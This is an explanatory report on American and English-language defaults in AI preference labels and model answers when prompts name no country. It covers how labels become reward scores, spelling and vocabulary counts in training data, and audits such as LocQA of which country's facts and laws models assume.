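# American and English-language defaults in AI preference labels when a prompt names no country

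## How an AI labeler judges a prompt that names no country

AI assistants learn much of their behavior from comparisons. A labeler, either a person or another AI model, reads a prompt and picks the better of two answers, and developers then train the assistant to write more answers like the ones picked. Many prompts don't say where the user lives. The best answer to a question about oven temperatures, tax dates or delivery addresses differs between Ohio and Leeds, so the labeler has to assume a country, knowingly or not. An AI labeler may well assume the United States. The US default is this assumption of American conventions or institutions when the prompt does not call for them. If this default decides enough comparisons, training can pass it on to the assistant.

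### How a preference label comes about

A preference label records that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the label as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, with no field for the user's country. The textbook warns against treating these labels as ground truth, because people make them under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

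An AI labeler is any model that supplies preference labels or scores in place of a person. It may be an AI judge, which is a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade answers, or a reward model, which has learned from earlier preference labels to give each answer a numerical score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the choice of labeler determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. If the labels never favor an answer for fitting the user's country, a reward model cannot learn that preference from them.

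The developers of a Cantonese assistant, described in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), lacked the resources to collect any human labels, so they had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash score every candidate answer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese and English models, describes a similar procedure in more detail. For each prompt, the developers drew four answers from the model they were training. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, graded most of the answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, and they dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Together with a small set of safety comparisons, this gave 154,561 pairs for the smaller of the two models.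 They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point.

The helpfulness prompt for gpt-oss-120b lists usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity as criteria, but names no user country. The closest it comes to indicating one is an instruction to write the assessment in Japanese, which also applied to English prompts. The judge in *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training judges to write a critique before they choose, receives only the conversation and the two answers. It must finish with either A or B, so it will pick a winner even when two answers are equally good and differ only in country.

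Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Contextualized Evaluations* that evaluators may judge such underspecified queries arbitrarily. Arbitrary judgments are fairly harmless if they vary randomly, because they cancel out over many thousands of pairs. A labeler that fills in the missing context the same way every time is a bigger problem, because its habit becomes part of what a model learns from the data.

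### From labels to scores

DPO trains directly on the pairs. Developers who want a reward model usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) gives the quantity to minimize as the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score that the reward model gives an answer and σ, the sigmoid function, turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

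Suppose a user asks how hot the oven should be for a chicken. Answer A gives 350 °F, answer B gives 180 °C, and the two are otherwise alike. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.7, it predicts that a labeler would prefer the Fahrenheit answer about 62% of the time, since σ(1.2 − 0.7) ≈ 0.62. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would give the same prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that pairwise data can identify only differences between rewards.

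The calculation also works in reverse, from labels to scores. If 62 of every 100 labels favor Fahrenheit when nothing else separates the answers, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.5. This mild preference in the labels becomes a bonus for Fahrenheit, which the reward model may also apply to recipes that no labeler saw.

A reward model also starts from an existing model. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's developers took the assistant Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a layer that outputs a single number as a proxy for quality, and trained the result on human preference pairs. If the original assistant associated American conventions with good answers, that association could plausibly carry over into the scores, even if the human labelers had no such leaning.

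### Locales and locale markers

A locale is a country or region together with its conventions for spelling, units, dates, currency and public institutions. Software engineers use the word more narrowly. W3C's *Language Tags and Locale Identifiers for the World Wide Web* (2026), a draft note from the web's main standards body, defines a locale as an identifier for a set of international preferences, such as number formats, calendars and common units of measurement. The tag "en-GB", for British English, is one such identifier. The broader sense is more useful for judging answers because it includes tax offices and emergency services as well as formats.

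A locale marker is a feature of an answer that shows which locale the answer assumes, such as the spelling "color", a temperature in °F, a dollar sign, or a mention of the IRS. A locale-unspecified prompt does not state the user's locale, even though the best answer depends on it. Many prompts that name no country fall outside this definition, such as a question about the boiling point of water in kelvin at a given pressure, which has the same answer everywhere.

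Locale markers come in three kinds.

*Presentation* covers spelling and vocabulary. A British reader who sees "color" or "zucchini" understands the answer, or can look up one word. The harm is irritation, or a few corrections if the text is going to a British teacher or employer.

*Convertible conventions* are units, date order and currency. The reader can convert the answer if it shows which convention it uses, but often it does not. The last day of the British tax year is 05/04 in British notation, which an American reads as May 4. The difference is even harder to notice with "gallon", because both countries use the same word. Unicode CLDR's *Measurement systems* lists the American gallon as about 3.79 liters and the British one as about 4.55, a fifth more. Currency only partly fits this group, since an exchange rate converts an American price into pounds but does not give the price in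 a British shop.

*Substance* covers laws, agencies, emergency numbers, and school and tax years. Readers can't calculate a British filing rule from an American one, so those who suspect an error have to find a new source. Many will have no reason to suspect one, because the answer is fluent and is correct for another country.

Errors therefore tend to be more serious in conventions than in presentation, and most serious in substance, where they are hardest to notice and to correct from the answer alone. This order doesn't always hold, since a missing unit can do more damage than a wrong agency name.

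Ordinary software has long had to fill in missing countries, and it often defaults to the United States too. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), the standard behind much of the world's date and number formatting, specifies that programs should expand plain "en" to "en-US" before they look up regional matters such as the measurement system. In a JavaScript conformance test on Searchfox, a code index, even a tag for an undetermined language expands to English, Latin script, United States. The Unicode default is public and can be overridden with a region setting, whereas an AI labeler's default has no such documentation, and users who ask the kinds of questions it grades have no setting to change.

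### Roasting a chicken, ending a tax year, coding an address form

The answer to "What temperature should I roast a chicken at?" uses units that vary by country but can be converted. Britain's Food Standards Agency gives 180 °C, or 160 °C in a fan oven, 350 °F or Gas Mark 4, for 45 minutes per kilogram plus 20 minutes. Listing all these settings serves nearly every kitchen but adds some clutter. An answer with only 350 °F and an answer with only 180 °C describe practically the same oven temperature (180 °C is 356 °F), so a labeler has no culinary reason to choose between them, and a consistent preference for one would be a preference about locale.

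An answer that leaves out the unit can do more harm. An American who reads "set the oven to 180" and turns the dial to 180 °F gets an oven at 82 °C. The US Department of Agriculture's *Roasting Those "Other" Holiday Meats* advises against cooking meat or poultry in an oven below 325 °F, because the food can stay too long at temperatures where bacteria multiply rapidly. A good labeler should mark down a temperature given without a unit, wherever the user lives.

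The country changes the substance of the answer to "When does the tax year end?", which *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example of an English question that means different things in different places. In the United States, the tax year ends on December 31 for anyone on the calendar year, although the IRS, the American tax agency, also recognizes fiscal years that end in other months. In Britain, it ends on 5 April. According to the British government's page *Deadlines*, the last tax year ran from 6 April 2025 to 5 April 2026, and online returns for it are due by 31 January 2027, with a penalty for lateness. A British user who relied on the American date could add up the wrong twelve months of income for that return.

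For a labeler, this prompt differs from the chicken because accuracy is among the criteria in the LLM-jp-4 grading prompt, and both dates are accurate somewhere. A judge that defaults to the United States would mark "5 April" as a factual error and could take off several points, rather than record a slight preference for one style over another. The US default may therefore have the largest effect on the prompts where a wrong answer harms users most, though that is a prediction from how the grading works and not yet a measurement.

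The best answer to a coding request can also depend on a country the prompt doesn't name, even though code can be tested. Suppose the prompt is "Write a web form that collects a customer's shipping address." One answer requires a state from a list of fifty and a five-digit ZIP code, while another asks for a country first and accepts any postal code. Both forms would pass a test that enters only American addresses, and the American form may look more careful because it checks what the customer types. But a customer in London with the postcode SW1A 1AA cannot submit it. A customer in Berlin can enter a five-digit postal code but has no state to select. The labeler would need information about where the customers are, and the user's own country wouldn't settle that, since a shop in Manchester may sell mainly to Americans.

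### Writing, preferring and training

Three claims about the US default are easy to confuse, but each needs a different kind of evidence: models write American answers, labelers prefer American answers, and training on labels makes models more American.

Researchers can study what models write by giving them prompts that name no country and counting the countries in the replies, as Mor-Lan and colleagues do with their LocQA test set. These counts are only indirect evidence about labelers because they don't involve choosing between two answers, though many labelers are themselves language models with similar training. A direct test would give labelers pairs of answers that differ only in country conventions, show each pair in both orders to control for a habit of picking whichever comes first, and record which answer they prefer. No published study appears to have done this. Testing the claim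 about training requires comparing one model before and after it learns from the labels, with nothing else changed. That condition is hard to meet in practice. For example, the LLM-jp-4 developers trained first on example answers and then on preference pairs, so a comparison across both stages could not separate their effects.

A labeler's preference doesn't always affect the assistant. The LLM-jp-4 rule requires a gap of 2 points to form a pair, so a one-point preference for Fahrenheit would never create a pair by itself, though it could still decide which of several good answers scored highest. Training can also make a model more American even if the labeler doesn't favor any country. If the model is better at American tax law and so writes about it in more detail, a labeler that rewards detail will pick the American answers.

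If both candidate answers are American, the labeler can only choose an American one, so the label carries no information about locale. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If each score r is a quality term q plus a bonus b for American conventions, then for two American answers, r(A) − r(B) = (q_A + b) − (q_B + b) = q_A − q_B. The bonus cancels, so such a pair can't be used to detect or correct it.

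This situation may be common, because developers often draw all the candidates from one model. Suppose a model gives the American answer to the tax-year question 90% of the time, and a developer samples four answers independently, as in the LLM-jp-4 procedure. All four will be American in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴), so even a labeler that picked the British answer whenever it had one would record an American winner that often. A high share of American answers among the winners is therefore weak evidence about the labeler unless the rejected answers are compared too. With this pro-British labeler, nearly all the rejected answers would be American, whereas a labeler indifferent to country would leave the American share at about 90% among both the winners and the rejected answers.

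## American English in training data, preference data and model output

The models that serve as AI labelers were trained on far more American English than British. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, measured this imbalance in training data, then looked for it in how models split words, the probabilities they assign and the answers they write. Their evidence covers spelling, vocabulary and phrasing, which are the mildest kind of locale marker. The study did not test labeling, since no model in it chooses between two answers.

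### Counting American and British words

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of words that mean the same thing in the two countries. In 1,538 pairs only the spelling differs, as in "color" and "colour". The other 275 pairs consist of different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". They counted both forms in six large text collections that developers use for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each pair they calculated:

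American share = American count / (American count + British count)

All six collections leaned American. For spelling pairs, the average American share was 73% in Wikipedia, between 75% and 77% in the four collections that contain web pages or a mixture of sources, and 87% in BookCorpus, a set of unpublished novels. Vocabulary leaned less strongly, from 61% in Wikipedia to 75% in BookCorpus.

Two earlier studies also found more American than British English in C4, one of the web collections. Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023), in *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, looked for two region-specific spellings in the same passage. Both were American in 74.6% of cases and both British in 14.7%. Chari, MacAvaney and Ounis (2023), in *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models*, counted documents that used the words of only one variety, and 70% of those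 were American. Nayeem and Rafiei's figures for C4 are 75% for spelling and 67% for vocabulary. The three teams counted different things, but their American shares all fall between 67% and 75%, so the direction of the imbalance is hard to doubt.

Developers then train the model further on example answers, conversations and preference labels. Nayeem and Rafiei audited 21 public datasets of this kind, with 11.6 million samples, and found 28.9 million occurrences of words on their list, of which 76.17% were American. The share was 80.94% across the nine datasets that contain preference labels, reward ratings or safety judgments. In all 21 datasets, most occurrences were American, from 65% in Databricks Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, to 90% in WizardLM Evol-Instruct.

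The two headline percentages are calculated from all occurrences pooled together, whereas the figures for the pretraining collections are averages across word pairs. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose "color" appears 900 times and "colour" 100 times, while "elevator" appears 5 times and "lift" 15 times. Averaging the two pairs gives 57.5% American, but pooling gives 88.7%, because "color" and "colour" account for 1,000 of the 1,020 occurrences.

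Pooling also gives large datasets more influence. OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, supplies 37% of all the occurrences, and its 72% American share lowers the overall figure. Among the nine preference and safety datasets, Nectar supplies 44% of the occurrences and is 85% American. The other eight together are about 78% American. The gap between 76% and 81% therefore depends heavily on which datasets are large.

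Word counts also misclassify some usage. The list treats "program" as American, but British programmers use it too, and it treats "lift" as British, but Americans use it as a verb. Spellings in "-ize" count as American even though some British publishers prefer them. Nayeem and Rafiei removed the pair "mail" and "post" from one preference dataset because "post" there usually meant an online post. These errors go in both directions and make the percentages less precise than reported, but they are very unlikely to have produced an American majority in all 27 collections.

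### DiAlign, a score for whole passages

A list of single words misses differences in phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". Nayeem and Rafiei therefore built DiAlign, which compares short runs of words with American and British books:

1. Split the text into every run of two to five consecutive words. Discard runs that contain the name of a person, organization or place, and runs made up entirely of very common words, such as "of the".
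2. Look up how often each remaining run appears in the American and the British books in Google Books Ngram, averaged over 1950 to 2022. Discard any run that is missing from either set.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of the American frequency divided by the British one. A positive result is evidence for American English and a negative one for British. Multiply its size by a weight, which is the difference between the two frequencies divided by their sum. If the run contains a word from the list of pairs, multiply again by 1.5.
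4. Add up the American and the British evidence separately. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals, and a score above 0.5 classifies the text as American.

Here is the calculation for a text in which only three runs survive the filters, with invented frequencies:

| Run of words | American frequency | British frequency | Log ratio | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
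| favorite color | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0.78 × 1.5 | 3.50 American |
| on the weekend | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 American |
| at university | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 British |

The American score is 4.70 / (4.70 + 0.33), or about 0.93. In a real text the runs overlap, and a word in the middle of a paragraph belongs to 14 of them. A single "color" can therefore strongly affect how DiAlign classifies a short answer.

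To test the score, Nayeem and Rafiei took 750 passages from HuffPost's US news and 750 from the BBC's coverage of England. DiAlign assigned 93.18% of them to the right country. Accuracy was 92.91% when the book frequencies were restricted to 2000–2022, so old books don't seem to distort the result. But the two outlets also differ in subject matter and house style, and nobody labeled the passages by hand, so accuracy on other kinds of text could be lower. DiAlign classified 72% to 80% of documents as American in samples of 10,000 from each pretraining collection, close to the word-count results.

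### Word pieces and probabilities

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and break up rare ones. Nayeem and Rafiei ran their word pairs through nine tokenizers. Where British and American English use different words, the British words took 13% to 19% more tokens in all nine. Where only the spelling differs, the British spellings took 3% to 5% more in eight, and the tokenizer of the Italian model Velvet showed no significant difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, needed an average of 2.57 tokens for a British word and 2.21 for its American equivalent, and 2.77 for a British spelling and 2.65 for the American one.

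Some of the spelling gap may come from length, since "colour" and "travelling" are each one letter longer than their American spellings. A developer's country made little difference. StableLM 2, from a British company, split every word on the list the same way GPT-4 did, because its developers had built on an American tokenizer.

A word that needs more tokens isn't necessarily one that the model finds less likely, so Nayeem and Rafiei tested probability separately. They put each spelling into the same bare sentence, such as "The word is color" and "The word is colour", and kept only pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens. For each sentence they calculated the average loss per token:

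loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gives each one. A higher loss means that the model gave the sentence's tokens lower probabilities. The test covered ten open models from five families, with a base version and a further-trained version from each.

The British sentence had a higher average loss than the American one in all ten models, and the gap was larger after further training in every family. The gap rose from 0.189 to 0.264 in Llama, from 0.210 to 0.400 in StableLM, from 0.213 to 0.234 in Ministral, from 0.226 to 0.340 in Gemma and from 0.303 to 0.420 in Falcon3. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the StableLM figures mean that the American version of a five-token sentence was about 2.9 times as probable as the British one before further training and about 7.4 times as probable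 after it.

Each model was tested on between 1,008 and 2,350 sentence pairs, and the British version had the higher loss in 100% of them. The full word list includes "aesthetic" and "dialogue" as British forms. Many Americans also use these spellings, so a few exceptions would be likely, but the filters for this test may have removed such pairs.

The widening gap is harder to interpret because further training often concentrates a model's probability on its most likely continuations, which would widen the gap between any common word and a rarer one. Running the same test on pairs of common and rare words with no regional difference would show how much of the change is specific to American English. Nayeem and Rafiei also point out that the base and trained versions differ in both data and procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause, including preference labels.

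A model that predicts "color" does not necessarily score an answer higher for using it. Chari and colleagues tested this for search engines, using models that score a document's relevance to a query. These models resemble reward models in form, although they score relevance rather than quality. In MS MARCO, a standard search collection used as the training data, 78% of the documents with region-specific words used American ones. The researchers converted each relevant document to American and to British spelling and compared the scores.

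Five of the six models usually gave the higher score to the version whose spelling matched the query's. With British queries, ELECTRA scored the British version higher in 89% of cases and the American version higher in 7%. With American queries, it scored the American version higher in 80% of cases and the British version higher in 8%. The exception was monoT5, which scored the British version higher more often even when the query was American, by 50% to 39%. So American training data did not produce a general bonus for American spelling in these models. But every query in this test contained a regional spelling, and a prompt that names no country may not, so the results don't show how a model would score the two versions without that cue.

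### Answers to "English" and "British English" prompts

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* that GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always replied in American spelling to prompts written in British spelling. Nielsen and colleagues had earlier found a weaker tendency toward American spelling in an older model, Google's T5. After an American spelling, T5 gave an 86% probability to the American spelling of a second word from their list, but after a British spelling it gave only 61% to the British one. With ten neutral words in between, the British figure fell to 52%, compared with 73% in C4, the text used to train T5.

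Nayeem and Rafiei took 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 300 from ELI5, a set of more conversational questions from Reddit. To remove spelling cues from the prompt, they excluded any question that contained a word from their list. They asked ten models to answer each question in about 50 words, once in "English" and once in "British English (en-GB)". The table gives the percentage of answers that DiAlign classified as American.

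| Model | Search questions, "English" | Search questions, "British English" | Reddit questions, "English" | Reddit questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 45.3 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.0 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.7 | 42.3 | 73.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 47.3 | 69.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.3 | 45.7 | 68.3 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 | 40.5 |
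| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7 | 48.0 | 72.3 | 38.7 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74.0 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 |
| Velvet 2B | 72.9 | 69.3 | 71.0 | 67.7 |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.7 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 63.3 |

When the prompt asked only for "English", every model wrote mostly American answers. With 300 questions per cell, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so most of the differences between models in those columns could be due to chance. There is no sign that answers from Chinese, French, Italian, British or Emirati models are much less American than those from US models.

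Asking for British English improved the seven larger models' results by 24 to 42 points but changed those of the three smallest by less than 8. Small models may be worse at following instructions. StableLM 2, for example, wrote an average of 83 words on the search questions when the prompt asked for exactly 50.

Some of the remaining American answers are not failures to follow the instruction. A 50-word explanation of why the sky is blue may contain no word that Britons and Americans spell differently, but DiAlign will still label it American or British based on small differences in phrasing. Under the "English" prompt, the models seem to roughly reproduce the mix of American and British English in their training data rather than exaggerate it. DiAlign classified 72% of Wikipedia documents as American, compared with 69% to 79% of answers to the search questions, depending on the model. All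 ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Preference training could still push a model away from its users' spelling. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose training stages are all public, copies a user's British spelling. The score fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.058 after preference training, on a scale where 1 means the replies differ as much as the users' requests do.

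### British English as a reference point

Nayeem and Rafiei chose British English because dictionaries and large book collections document it well, and because schools and governments in many former colonies adopted its conventions. But British English does not represent the English of those countries, so an assistant could move from American to British English without getting closer to how people write in Lagos or Singapore. A reader in Delhi may accept "colour" and still want large sums in lakh and crore (100,000 and 10 million), which would appear in neither the American nor the British column.

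Studies that measure other varieties separately have found different patterns. Fleisig and colleagues tested ten kinds of English and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo imitated Nigerian and Indian English more often than Jamaican English, which has fewer speakers. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compared the word pairs in Llama models' answers with those in Nigerian and American texts. Further training moved Llama 2 toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Scale AI, which hires people to label data, closed its platform in Nigeria between the two releases.

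Chooi suggests that Nigerian labelers influenced the earlier model, which used fewer contractions, as formal Nigerian English does. The evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from one model in each family, the Nigerian and American texts may differ in subject as well as style, and Meta's use of Scale AI's Nigerian workers is an inference. If Chooi is right, though, the people who supply labels can shift a model's English in ways that counting "color" and "colour" would not detect.

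### Chosen answers minus rejected answers

Nayeem and Rafiei report one share per dataset and do not separate chosen from rejected answers in the main text or the appendices, so the 80.94% in preference and safety data is not evidence that labelers prefer American answers.

Imagine three datasets of 10,000 pairs each, in which every answer is recognizably American or British:

| Dataset | American among chosen | American among rejected | American overall | Chosen minus rejected |
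|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 81% | 81% | 0 points |
| B | 90% | 72% | 81% | +18 points |
| C | 72% | 90% | 81% | −18 points |

The labels in A favor neither country, those in B favor American answers, and those in C favor British ones, but an audit that pooled all the answers would give the same result for all three.

The difference in the last column comes entirely from mixed pairs, in which one answer is American and the other British. In dataset B, American answers must win 1,800 more of these pairs than they lose. If there are 2,400 mixed pairs, that means 2,100 wins and 300 losses, a win rate of 87.5%. If there are 3,600, it means 2,700 wins and 900 losses, or 75%. Because the same 18-point difference can reflect a stronger or a weaker preference, a useful audit would also report the number of mixed pairs and the American win rate among them. It should count answers rather than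 words, because otherwise an answer that uses "color" ten times would count ten times as much as one that uses it once.

Pairs with one American and one British answer may be scarce. If 81% of answers were American and the two answers in a pair were independent, 66% of pairs would be American on both sides, 31% mixed and 4% British on both sides. The real share of mixed pairs is probably lower, because both answers often come from the same model and respond to the same spelling in the question. The high American share matters for labeling because it gives a reward model few chances to learn when a British answer would be better.

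*Rejected Dialects* (2025) used a classifier built from geotagged tweets and census data to estimate how closely texts in RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models, resembled the English of different groups. The average score for African American Language was 0.06 among both chosen and rejected answers. For white-aligned English, it was 0.66 among chosen answers and 0.68 among rejected ones.

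There is almost no difference, but an average over the whole set could hide a strong preference in a few mixed pairs. RewardBench is also a test set, so its labels don't show what reward models learned from. The study separately scores samples of the public datasets used to train these models and finds averages between 0.05 and 0.08, so African American Language was rare there too. Making the same two-column table for American and British English would require only a word list and public datasets, and Nayeem and Rafiei have already done counts on several of these datasets.

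Even a large positive difference might not reflect a preference for American spelling. Many preference datasets pair answers from different models, and if the stronger model also writes more American English, American answers will win more often for reasons unrelated to spelling. Using only pairs of similar-length answers from the same model would reduce this problem, and testing answers that differ only in spelling would remove nearly all of it.

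## Which country's facts and laws models assume

Two audits published in 2026 measured which country's facts and laws models supply when a prompt names no country. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked short factual questions in 12 languages and found that many replies to non-English questions gave American answers. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked about public rules and services in English and Chinese and found that the language of the prompt strongly influenced which country the models assumed. Neither study tested labelers, but a model that defaults to American rules when it answers may also favor them when it grades.

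### The LocQA questions

Mor-Lan and colleagues wrote 44 questions whose answers vary by country but change little over time, such as "When does the fiscal year start?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Sixteen bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and looked up the answers for countries where each language has at least a million native speakers. A second annotator checked every translation and answer. The resulting test set, LocQA, has 2,156 answers, one for each question in each of 49 locales. A locale is a country paired with a language, so the United States appears under both English and Spanish.

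The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them instructions or examples. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each reply with the known answers and listed those the reply presented as correct.

A simple count of American answers would be misleading, because some of them are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, for example. LocQA's global bias score therefore subtracts the matches that would occur by coincidence. For one question in one language:

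score = (1 if the reply includes the American answer, otherwise 0) − (share of the language's locales where that answer is also right)

The researchers average this over all the questions in each language, then over the 11 languages other than English, so the global score does not cover English prompts.

LocQA has seven French-speaking locales, and one of them, Canada, shares the code +1 with the United States. When the question "What is my international telephone country code?" is asked in French, the expected share of answers that match the US code is therefore 1/7, or about 0.14.

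| Reply | Includes +1? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| France +33 | No | 0 − 0.14 = −0.14 |
| France +33, United States +1 | Yes | 1 − 0.14 = +0.86 |
| France +33, Canada +1 | Yes | 1 − 0.14 = +0.86 |

The last reply mentions only French-speaking countries and is entirely correct, but it scores the same as the one that mentions the United States. The score depends on whether the American answer appears anywhere in the reply, whereas the expected share is calculated as if each reply gave one answer from one locale. A model that lists many countries can therefore get a high score without favoring the United States. The problem is greatest in Spanish, which has 20 locales, and French. It can't arise in Hebrew, Hindi, Italian or Japanese, which have one locale each.

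### American answers in other languages

On average, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies to non-English questions, compared with an expected 26%. The difference is the study's headline score of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the replies by how the American element came in:

| Type | Share of replies | Example |
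|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the reply adds the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | A Korean question about the telephone code gets +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan |
| Selection: several answers are valid, and the reply gives the one that matches the United States | 8.7% | A Spanish question about the emergency number gets 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
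| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | 6.5% | A French question about when the constitution was signed gets September 17, 1787 |
| Framing: the reply uses the United States as a point of comparison | 1.4% | A Spanish question about verb forms gets an answer for Spanish and a comparison with English |

The remaining American answers were coincidentally correct.

These types differ a lot in how much harm they do and how clearly they show a US default. After an intrusion, the Korean user still has the right code and only has to skip a line. Selection is ambiguous evidence because Mexico has more Spanish speakers than any other country, so a model that answered for the largest group would also say 911. Erasure is the clearest sign of a US default. It happened in about one reply in 15, much less often than the headline figure of 50% might suggest.

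A model can score low without adapting well to other countries. Replies that contain none of the known answers, which may be refusals or vague generalities, lower the score because they lack the American answer. The judge put 18.2% of replies from instruction-tuned models in this group, and as many as 51% for one model. When Mor-Lan and colleagues left these replies out, the ranking of the models stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.81).

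### English questions and the size of a country

For English, Mor-Lan and colleagues used a regional score that compares countries with the same language:

regional score = (a country's share of the matches in the model's replies) / (its expected share)

A country's expected share is what it would get if the model picked a country at random for each question and gave that country's answer. A score above 1 means that a country appears more often than expected, and a score below 1 means less often. If Australia's expected share were 14% and its actual share 10%, it would score about 0.7. An answer that is right in several countries counts for all of them, so "911" counts for both the United States and Canada.

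Among the seven English-speaking countries in LocQA, the United States was over-represented, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia were under-represented. This is the study's most relevant result for English-language labeling, and it suggests a US default.

Population may partly explain which country models assume. Across all languages with several locales, larger countries tended to score higher (r = 0.64). The best-fitting curve was logarithmic, with a country scoring about 0.19 higher if it had ten times as many speakers and about 0.38 higher if it had a hundred times as many. Models therefore favored large countries, but by much less than they would if they weighted each speaker equally.

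Population explained 41% of the variation in scores, so other causes could explain much of the rest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was under-represented in French despite having tens of millions of French speakers, while France was over-represented. A country's wealth and the amount of text it publishes online are plausible reasons, but the study did not test them.

### Differences by subject

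The global score also varied by subject. The table covers instruction-tuned models and non-English questions. Its last column divides the score by the subject's highest possible score, because a US default has little effect on the score when most countries share the American answer.

| Subject | American answer observed | Expected | Global score | Score as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
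| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 | 43% |
| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 | 37% |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 | 10% |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 | 11% |

Law has the lowest global score, but this is only weakly reassuring because the category contains just three questions, and two of them, on jaywalking fines and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers that many countries share. Questions on the drinking age, the driving age and parental leave are also about law, but they fall under "state and country", the category with the highest score.

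LocQA's five calendar questions ask about public holidays, the days of the weekend, the first workday, the return to school and the fiscal year. They come closest to an audit of holiday and calendar assumptions, but they are too few to show which assumptions cause problems. The language questions instead measure whether a model assumes English, as it does when it answers a Hindi question about the first letter of the alphabet with "A". The United States is involved only because LocQA uses it as the reference for English.

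### Errors that remain when the prompt names the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that named the country, such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" They then calculated the share of each model's errors that involved the American answer. This share tended to be larger in more accurate models (r = 0.49), and the correlation was stronger among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly (r = 0.64).

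The American share of errors can be higher in a better model even when it makes fewer American errors. Suppose one model makes 100 errors, 10 of them American, and a better model makes 20, 5 of them American. The share rises from 10% to 25% while the number falls by half. The judge also recorded any mention of the American answer, even as a comparison, so some of these cases are less serious than they sound. Still, the result suggests that American errors decline more slowly than other errors as models improve.

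Small models may make little use of the country named in a prompt. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) built 1,700 pairs in which the same question has different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. They trained their own models on news articles and tested whether changing the country in the prompt moved a model's scores toward the right answer for both countries. A 3-billion-parameter model passed on 21% of pairs, and a version trained with each article's web address, country and continent passed on 24%. For 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6% and 8%.

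These models are far smaller than the best assistants, so the rates are weak evidence about a large AI judge. The rates are a warning for developers who use small reward models, because adding the user's country to a prompt may not change the scores much.

### Sixty prompts about public rules

LocQA's questions have factual answers of a few words. Wang and Suresh tested broader questions about government, using 60 short prompts such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching versions in English and Chinese.

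Four American and three Chinese models answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, producing 2,520 answers. In the first condition, the researchers added no system prompt (instructions a model receives before the user's message). In the second, the system prompt asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and in the third, it included the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response." A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labeled the country whose rules the answer mainly used. A second person relabeled 150 answers and agreed with the first annotator on 83% of them.

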